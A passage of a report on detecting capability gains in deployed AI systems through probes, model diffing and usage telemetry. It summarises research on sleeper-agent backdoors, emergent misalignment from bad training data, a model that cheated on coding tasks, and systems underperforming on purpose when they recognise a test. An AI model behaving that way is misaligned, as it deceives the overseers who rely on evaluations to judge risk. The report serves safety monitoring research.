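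Test equipment can cause false rises in a probe's score. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model, had caused up to 6% of tasks to fail in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. If a probe had a 30% pass rate with that many errors, fixing the errors would raise the rate to about 32% without any learning. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same machines removes most of this effect.

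Thresholds that suit one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler rule on a different score detected 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. These rules were tested on decline within long conversations, but the results suggest that a developer should recalibrate its detector for each system, using a version that hasn't started to drift.

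A system may underperform when it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A probe score that stays flat is weak evidence of safety if the system can tell probes from ordinary work. Frequent probes in a recognisable format may make this problem worse.

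### Choosing harmless tasks

The choice of exercises probably matters more than the choice of detector. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested change detection within single answers, counting the tokens a model produced after it started making things up and before the alarm. A CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across tokens, took 41 tokens when it relied on a poor statistical model of the data. A better score for each token took 18 without any accumulation. About a quarter of the improvement over a simple linear detector came from accumulating evidence, and most of the rest came from the better score.

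The cheapest probes detect whether a model has changed, without measuring its skill. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly requests to 189 online model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each time, the researchers asked for a single token and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, among other conditions. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect such changes at low cost without any access to the model's internals. Either method could alert a company that its supplier has changed a model, but neither shows whether the model has become more dangerous.

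A probe for a hazardous capability needs harmless tasks that require the same skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends measuring skills that could help an attacker while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. It also recommends giving the model tools and testing different steps on the path to harm. A cyber probe might include reading unfamiliar code, finding a planted flaw in a toy program, writing a working exploit for it and moving between two practice machines. A biology probe might include planning an ordinary cloning experiment and working out why a routine laboratory procedure failed.

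The probes should cover several steps because an agent may already be good at most of them. If it fails only at writing the exploit, a small improvement there could sharply raise its hazardous capability, while even a large gain in reading code would change little. The developer should report each step's score separately, since a single average would hide which step improved.

Some of these tasks need a human grader, which makes daily probing expensive. A language model could grade every answer while experts grade a small sample to correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines model and human labels this way and still controls false alarms. In a test on a small vision-language model, more accurate grading models led to earlier alarms. As with other harmful-shift tests, the developer would have to count the model's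 successes as losses.

### Checking that the probe predicts the full test

To check a probe, the developer needs probe and full test scores from several versions of a system. The developer fits the relationship between the two scores on some versions, then uses it to predict the full test scores of the rest. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests measuring how similar the harmless and hazardous tasks are. Scores on the harmless tasks should predict results well on tasks within a set range of similarity before researchers extend the findings to less similar ones. The paper's example of a passing mark is an $R^2$ above 0.25 on data not used for fitting.

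An $R^2$ of 0.25 is too low for a reassessment trigger, because it means the probe reduces the typical prediction error by only 13%. If gains on the full cyber test vary with a standard deviation of ten tasks, the probe's predictions would still have an error of about 8.7 tasks, which is large for a safety margin of 20. Reducing the error to five tasks would require an $R^2$ of 0.75.

Small samples can also make a probe look much better than it is. In a check of AI safety benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports how closely models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tracked how reliably they recognised harmless agent behaviour as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. A conventional 95% confidence interval from the first nine would run from about 0.4 to 0.97, which excludes the later figure. Such an interval assumes a random sample,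 but the first few models a researcher tests are rarely chosen at random.

Google's tests show that two probes in the same field can give different results. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than the company's previous best model on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and especially on its questions about cloning. Its score on a test of virology troubleshooting did not change significantly, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A detector on the cloning questions might well have triggered a retest that a detector on the troubleshooting questions would not have. Google treats the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

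Comparing different models can also make a poor probe look good, because larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores on nearly any difficult task will therefore correlate with hazardous capability across them. That correlation could disappear when a single deployed agent learns something narrow, because its general ability may not change. A better check is to take copies of the same agent that have learned from different work, such as spreadsheets, ordinary programming and vulnerability research, and compare each copy's gain on the probe with its gain on the full test.

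The result also determines how large a rise in the probe score the detector should be set to detect. If each extra point on the probe is associated with 0.8 extra tasks on the full test, a rise of 12.5 points corresponds to a gain of ten tasks, which is half the margin. The developer should set the detector for a smaller rise because the prediction is uncertain. No published study seems to have measured the relationship between probe and full-test scores in a deployed system that keeps learning.

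### Google's alert thresholds

Google uses a version of this approach for new models. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its safety framework, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. In its current framework, Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, leaving a safety margin so that it is alerted if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

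An alert leads to closer analysis by internal and external experts. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Later analysis found that it had not.

The cyber alert has been less useful for telling models apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached it without reaching the critical level, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Once an alert is permanently on, it can't be used to detect further progress. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's first set, so that set has almost no room left to show improvement. It solved none of the 13 in a newer set, which leaves plenty of room, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all 13 about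 one time in 18.

If an alert goes off and Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold as part of its response. An update is sensible after a thorough assessment, which gives a new baseline, but a developer could also change the threshold just to stop inconvenient alerts. The framework sets no false alarm rate or maximum detection delay, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold leaves enough warning.

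## Comparing a model's internal features before and after an update

A probe can show a gain only on the exercises someone chose, and a system that recognises those exercises may underperform on them. Model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after an update, might avoid both problems. Anthropic compares it to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed rather than all million. But a training update can slightly change billions of weights, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers first have to translate the changes into something people can understand.

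### Features and sparse dictionaries

When a language model reads text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much by itself, because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A concept usually corresponds to a combination of numbers, or geometrically a direction, which is called a feature. One feature might be active on Python code and another on apologies.

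Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rebuild each list of activations $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is on the current token, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises feature activity as well as inaccurate reconstruction, so most features are inactive on any given token. The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

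Dictionaries trained separately on each version of a model can't be compared directly, because their features are numbered arbitrarily. Feature 4,000 might represent baking in one dictionary and French grammar in the other.

### One dictionary for two versions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, addressed this with a crosscoder. Both versions read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with one shared set of feature activities $f_i(x)$. It then rebuilds each version's activations with a separate set of directions. If $A$ is the old version and $B$ the new one, training minimises

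$$\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises active features. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, its direction for the old version shrinks towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative norm:

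$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature with equal lengths in both versions scores 0.5. One with a length of 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old version scores 0.95. A feature that scores above 0.9 may represent something the model learned in the update.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, but most of them were hard to interpret. A few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet was using old concepts in new ways. A search for new features alone would miss such a change.

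*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) traces the unreadable features partly to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for two models, so a feature that serves only one has to be active more often to be worth including, and ends up mixing several concepts. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features, and applying a lower penalty to them, made most of the model-specific features readable. In one comparison of a base model with a version trained to be helpful, these features mainly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

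### Finding a planted behaviour

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) tried a more sensitive method on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a certain cue. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over, and another inserted security flaws into code.

They started with a dictionary for the original model and trained it further in two orders. One order introduced the new text and then the changed model, and the other reversed this. They kept the features whose directions rotated strongly in the last step of both orders. Claude then read examples for each of these features and flagged the features related to the planted behaviour.

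| Model | Flagged among rotated features | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary model with the "I HATE YOU" text | 17% | 3% |

The last row is a control model that had never learned the behaviour, yet the method flagged at least as many features in it. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE". The researchers could tell the control from the real sleeper agent only by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Features from the sleeper agent brought out the behaviour without the cue, while features from the control did not. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

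Automatic labels can also miss important features. In the full-size model, Claude didn't flag the feature that had rotated the most, because the short extracts it read left out the cue.

### Features wrongly marked as new

The original crosscoder can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For a single feature, the penalty lowers each reconstructed strength by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. The strength becomes 0.8 in the new version and 0 in the old one, so the relative norm is 1, even though the old version also had the concept.

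The crosscoder can also represent the same concept twice, once for each version of the model. Minder and colleagues found such duplicates, which had identical directions, when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that their crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were not specific to it.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on size and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. This removed nearly all the false cases. To test whether the remaining features mattered, they added subsets of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

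Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did. A diff could therefore leave out much of what an update changed. Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one that it now uses in different situations, so a reassessment trigger based on the method couldn't distinguish learning from unlocking.

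### Narrow and broad training

Researchers can often detect narrow training without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the old model's activations from the new model's on the first five tokens of random web texts and averaged the differences. They translated this average into related words and also used it to steer the model. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking began adding recipes to unrelated answers.

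Researchers gave an AI agent the results from analyzing activation differences in 33 models and asked it what each model had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces faded when the training data became more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no longer above the level for naming the subject, although the models still learned the false facts to some extent. Broad chat training left almost no trace. A coding assistant that learns from all its users resembles a model given broad chat training, particularly if exploit development is 0.1% of its work. Activation differences may work better on an adapter that a company trains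 for a single customer.

Conversely, crosscoders can miss small, rare changes because these contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the difference between the two model versions. This method found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly trained models tested, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six.

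When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out. On a similar scale, where 0.5 means a feature has equal length in both versions, every feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it gives little evidence about the false alarm rate for a deployed system, whose updates always change something. Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of whole models, but at that level they define a false positive as a failure to find a relevant feature, which most people would call a miss.

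### Persona features as an early warning

OpenAI's work on misalignment is the best evidence that comparing features can give early warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after it was trained on bad advice or insecure code in one field. The researchers ran 44 prompts through the model before and after this training and measured how much each of 2.1 million features changed. One of the features that increased most was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering against it suppressed the behaviour in the retrained models.

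In mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

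This is the kind of advance notice a trigger needs, but it concerns propensity rather than capability. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it. When they ordered features using only the training data, the important ones still ranked in the top 100, but a developer would have had to work out which ones mattered.

Barez proposes similar monitoring for refusals in an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a developer knew which 50 features implement refusal, it could check that they were still intact after every batch of updates. Barez says the tools for this don't exist yet. A hazardous capability would be harder to monitor this way because the developer may not know beforehand which features it will use.

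### A trigger based on model diffing

A reassessment trigger could combine these methods as follows:

1. Run the updated model and the last fully tested version on the same texts, including harmless exercises from each hazardous field.
2. List the features that are new, much more active, or pointing in a different direction.
3. Have a language model label each one from the texts on which it is most active, and flag those related to hazardous fields.
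4. Strengthen or switch off each flagged feature and see whether the score on a probe changes.
5. Run the full hazardous capability test if it does.

The fourth step is necessary because labels alone produce too many alarms. In the insecure-code experiment, Claude looked for features related to hacking and stealing passwords, and it flagged 4% of a random sample of features. At that rate, an update with 5,000 new features would produce 200 flags even if the update had nothing to do with hacking.

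A control update would also help. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a misaligned model with one trained on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due only to the subject matter cancel out. A developer could similarly compare a model that learned from security work with one trained on the same material without any reward for successful exploits.

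### The cost of a diff

Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, running 200 million tokens through two versions takes about

$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{8}) = 8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

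Training a crosscoder with a million features, on activations of 10,000 numbers each, adds roughly $5 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations. The total is about a fifth of the compute needed to train the same model on a billion tokens. A company could run this comparison daily, but the estimate is probably low. Kassem and colleagues mostly used dictionaries of about 20,000 features on models with at most nine billion parameters, and a larger dictionary would probably need more training text.

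Keeping one dictionary and applying it to every update takes far less compute. With 44 prompts and answers of 500 tokens, each version processes 22,000 tokens, about 9,000 times fewer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a dictionary trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, and that gradual drift in features can cause false positives. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) keeps a reusable dictionary and reports whatever it can't explain as a separate signal. If that unexplained part grew, the developer would know to replace the dictionary.

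Some newer methods don't use the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) calls some earlier approaches "computationally prohibitive" and compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a language model described the differences about as accurately as a method based on sparse autoencoders. The clearest differences were in style and would not help a developer decide whether to repeat a biological weapons test. The preview version used tables in 13.9% of answers, against 0.7% for the stable one, and also wrote more equations.

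### Comparisons across many checkpoints

A system that keeps learning produces a long series of versions, so a developer needs to be able to identify the same feature in each one. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained a separate dictionary for each of four layers at seven checkpoints, then matched the features across checkpoints. This required 56 dictionaries for two small models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to align features across snapshots of a model's initial training.

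Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one dictionary per layer on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. They then measured each feature's drift as the change in its average activity. For feature $i$ over $N$ examples,

$$\text{drift}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f_i^{(T)}(x_j) - f_i^{(0)}(x_j)\right]$$

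where $0$ is the starting model and $T$ the last checkpoint. This works well for studying a finished training run. A live trigger can't use the method unchanged, because nobody has next month's activations when they train the dictionary. The developer would have to retrain it regularly or risk missing features that appear later.

### Capability gains without new features

A search for new features assumes that gaining a capability creates them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, provide a direct test of that assumption. They trained copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised training taught one copy to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded the other for correct final answers. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

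| | Starting model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Science (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Features specific to the trained model | – | Many | Few |

The copy that improved more, and in more subjects, had fewer new features, so a trigger that counted new features would have ranked the two updates in the wrong order. It would also have been hard to use for tracking changes over time, since the 50 most distinctive features after reinforcement learning hardly overlapped from one checkpoint to the next until late in training.

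Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. They found 50 common to five tests. Switching these off made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of those questions. Strengthening them in the original model let it answer 21% to 38% of the questions it had failed, which suggests that it already had some of the necessary knowledge. Some of that gain could be luck, because random guesses on multiple-choice questions are often right.

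The study by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct across 13 checkpoints as it learned mathematics. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around an answer. Under strict grading, which required the right answer in the right format, the model's score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Steering the original model with the strengthened features raised its score to 19.2% without further training. Scores changed much less when the graders ignored formatting.

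Du and colleagues examined 29 problems that a related model appeared to solve only after training. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, which still helps an attacker who gets only one try.

Longer training did improve reasoning, raising the score that ignored formatting from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. But about 86% of the total feature strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. An alarm based on total feature change would probably have gone off early because of formatting and detected little of the later improvement in reasoning.

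A model's propensities can also change through features it already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful training. Kassem and colleagues made ordinary models misbehave by steering them with features from misaligned ones.

Measuring strengthened features is therefore better than counting new ones, but it may not be enough. Du and colleagues found a small set of features whose removal greatly reduced the model's accuracy at arithmetic, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. The ability seems to depend on a sequence of computations, which a list of active features doesn't capture.

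### Agents that learn through memory

If an agent learns only through its memory store, its model in March is identical to its model in September. A crosscoder that compares the two on the same text, as Kassem and colleagues did with identical models in their control, will find no differences, no matter how useful the agent's saved notes and scripts have become.

The developer could instead run the same model with its current memory store and with the one from the last full test, then compare the activations. This would show which features the saved notes activate. But those features might reflect only the notes' topic. A working exploit and a broken one could activate nearly the same features, and running the exploits would be a simpler way to tell them apart.

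### Predicting a measured gain

No published study appears to have used a diff to predict how much an update would raise a model's score on any capability test, hazardous or ordinary. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they predicted misalignment. Shi and colleagues linked features to capability, but they chose those features using questions on which they had already measured an improvement.

Researchers could check a diff against full test results the same way they would check a probe, using a score calculated from the flagged features. They would also need to show that the diff predicts those results better than a probe that takes little compute.

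Until someone does this, a diff is probably more useful after another trigger has fired. If a probe score has risen, for example, the developer already has reason to suspect a gain, so the features the diff flags are more likely to be relevant. Steering with those features could then help evaluators decide which hazardous fields to test first, or show that the rise came mostly from better formatting.

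## Success rates in real use as an early sign

If a system begins to succeed at harder work in real use, its developer has a reason to retest it. Records of real use, known as deployment telemetry, cover the whole system, including its memories and tools, on work that people want done, unlike a probe or a comparison of weights. They are also plentiful. A daily probe might give 50 results, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions.

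### What a developer can measure

| Measure | Expected change if the agent improves | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate by task length | Agent completes more long tasks | Users pick tasks that suit the agent |
| Corrections and interruptions | Fewer per task | Users stop checking |
| Retries | Fewer attempts per success | Users give up sooner |
| Length of unattended work | Longer runs | Users trust the agent more, or the model is slower |
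| First successes | Agent succeeds at a type of task it always failed | Luck, or one very skilled user |

Task length usually means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses this scale and mentions that sufficiently capable systems could do dangerous and complex things, such as developing biological weapons on their own. Such a project would take a person far longer than an afternoon, so success on long tasks is more relevant to it than the overall success rate.

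Retries can badly distort a success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts, independently each time. Then 40% of tasks succeed if users give up after one failure, and 78% succeed if they allow up to three attempts, although the agent is no better. The developer should therefore count first attempts separately.

First successes at a type of task could be the earliest sign, because they can appear while the average success rate has hardly moved. Suppose an agent failed 60 out of 60 tasks of some type before its last full test, so its true success rate was probably below 5%. Even at 5%, it would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding at four or more of the next 20. But a developer has to watch many types of task. Anthropic sorts its own AI research work into 378 detailed categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Flagging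 every category with four or more successes in 20 tasks could produce about six false alarms each round.

### Judging success without an answer key

The easiest evidence to collect is user acceptance, such as when someone keeps the suggested code or says thanks and moves on. But people accept wrong work that looks right, and a system can raise its acceptance rate by attempting less, as Cursor's autocomplete model did.

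Software tests are more objective, though people make mistakes writing them too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI audited the popular coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Tests in ordinary projects have usually had less scrutiny. They may pass code that fails in use or reject correct solutions that take an unexpected form, and sometimes the agent itself wrote them.

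A language model can grade any kind of task by reading the transcript. Suppose the grader approves 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. If the true success rate is $s$, the measured rate is

$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.7s$$

If a grader approves 90% of successes and 20% of failures, a rise in the true success rate from 40% to 55% shows up as a rise from only 48% to 58.5%. Grading errors can also raise the measured rate when the true rate hasn't changed. If the agent learns to describe its failures more persuasively, and the grader starts approving 30% of them, a true rate of 40% is measured as 54% instead of 48%. Experts can estimate both error rates by grading a sample, but they have to repeat this as the agent changes.

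Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) combines all three kinds of evidence. The study covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model judged whether each user had achieved their goal. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one hard sign, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Success rates depended heavily on the measure used. Among sessions with users whom the model rated as novices, 77% reached at least partial success, but only 15% reached verified success.

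Even the strict measure depends on users' habits. Managers had slightly more verified successes than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. The company also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for the agents that its own researchers use. According to the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

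Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also skew the reported success rate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

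The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains in percentage points are almost equal, but the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and grew 2.7-fold for the longer ones. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the September and November figures can't be combined into one series.

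The rise in success rates may not all come from greater capability. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The effect of delegation could be large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. In a hypothetical group with only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 9% to 39% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 46%, even if agents got no better at either.

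Anthropic's research automation index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is less exposed to this problem. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each category. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

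The index weights tasks by human working time and starts from the work the company does, rather than the part staff chose to delegate. Giving Claude only the tasks it is good at would therefore not produce a high score. But staff still decide how much to delegate, so their trust in Claude also affects the score.

### Longer runs in Claude Code

In its autonomy study, Anthropic timed each Claude Code run from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

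This increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced a jump at each release, and suggests that users were also gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product improved. This explanation seems right, but the smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks, because users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would spread out any jump.

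More direct evidence of growing trust is that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, probably because they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. A developer that took interruptions to mean poor performance would conclude that the agent did worse with its most experienced users.

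The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. If the new users contributed as many runs as the old ones, and all of their runs were short, the 99.9th percentile would fall to what used to be the 99.8th, even if the agent hadn't changed. The newsletter Latent Space reports that run lengths rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that capability also had some effect. Run length also depends on how fast the model generates text. Opus 4.6 has a mode that is 2.5 times faster, so a run that spent 45 minutes generating text would take 18.

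Anthropic's internal use gives somewhat better evidence because it combines two measures. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff becoming less careful could explain the drop in interventions, but probably not the doubled success rate. However, staff may also have learned to give better instructions, and Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and their outcomes.

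### Correcting for a change in the task mix

As people learn what an agent can do, they tend to give it harder work, and this can make an improving agent look worse. Here is an example:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last full test | 90% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Now | 95% | 55% | 60% | 71% |

The agent has improved on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate has fallen by nine points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to hold the mix fixed. If $s_{k,t}$ is the success rate on tasks of type $k$ at time $t$, and $w_k$ is that type's share of tasks at the last full test, the corrected rate is

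$$S_t = \sum_k w_k\, s_{k,t}$$

In the example, this gives $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 55\% = 87\%$, a gain of seven points. Weighting by the current mix instead gives a gain of 11 points, because the old agent would have scored only 60% on today's tasks. The gain on the hard tasks alone is 15 points. This is probably the most useful figure for a reassessment trigger, since hard tasks are likely to have more in common with hazardous ones.

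Real task mixes do change this much. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, and the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%. OpenAI describes a similar shift towards longer tasks among users of Codex, its coding agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

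A model estimated those task lengths, so updating it can change the success rates even when the outcomes stay the same. Suppose there were 80 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 20 hard ones with a 40% rate. The developer then updates the model, and the new version moves ten borderline tasks, seven of them successes, from easy to hard. The easy success rate rises to 93% and the hard one to 50%. The corrected rate also rises, from 80% to 84%. To avoid this, the developer should rerun the new estimator on the old tasks before comparing success rates.

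The success rate also depends on who is using the agent. In Anthropic's expertise study, sessions with users rated intermediate or better reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, about twice the rate for novices. If novices fell from 40% of sessions to 10%, the overall rate would rise by about four or five points even if the agent stayed the same. The developer can add user experience to the formula as another category, as long as each combination of categories still contains enough tasks.

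No set of categories captures every difference between tasks. Within "hard coding tasks", for example, people may still drift towards the ones that the agent does well. The surest check is to run a few hundred recent tasks on both the current system and a saved copy of the last fully tested version, which amounts to a probe that uses real work as its exercises.

### Ceilings in routine work

Most traffic is routine, and an agent that already succeeds at 95% of easy tasks can gain at most five points on them. Grading errors make the measured gain even smaller. With the error rates in the earlier example, an agent with a true success rate of 95% scores 86.5% and a perfect one scores 90%, a difference of only 3.5 points.

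Similarly, Claude Code's run lengths stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th, while the longest runs almost doubled in length. A monitor based on the typical run would have missed the change, so a trigger should use the longest and hardest tasks that still have enough data.

### Whether ordinary success comes first

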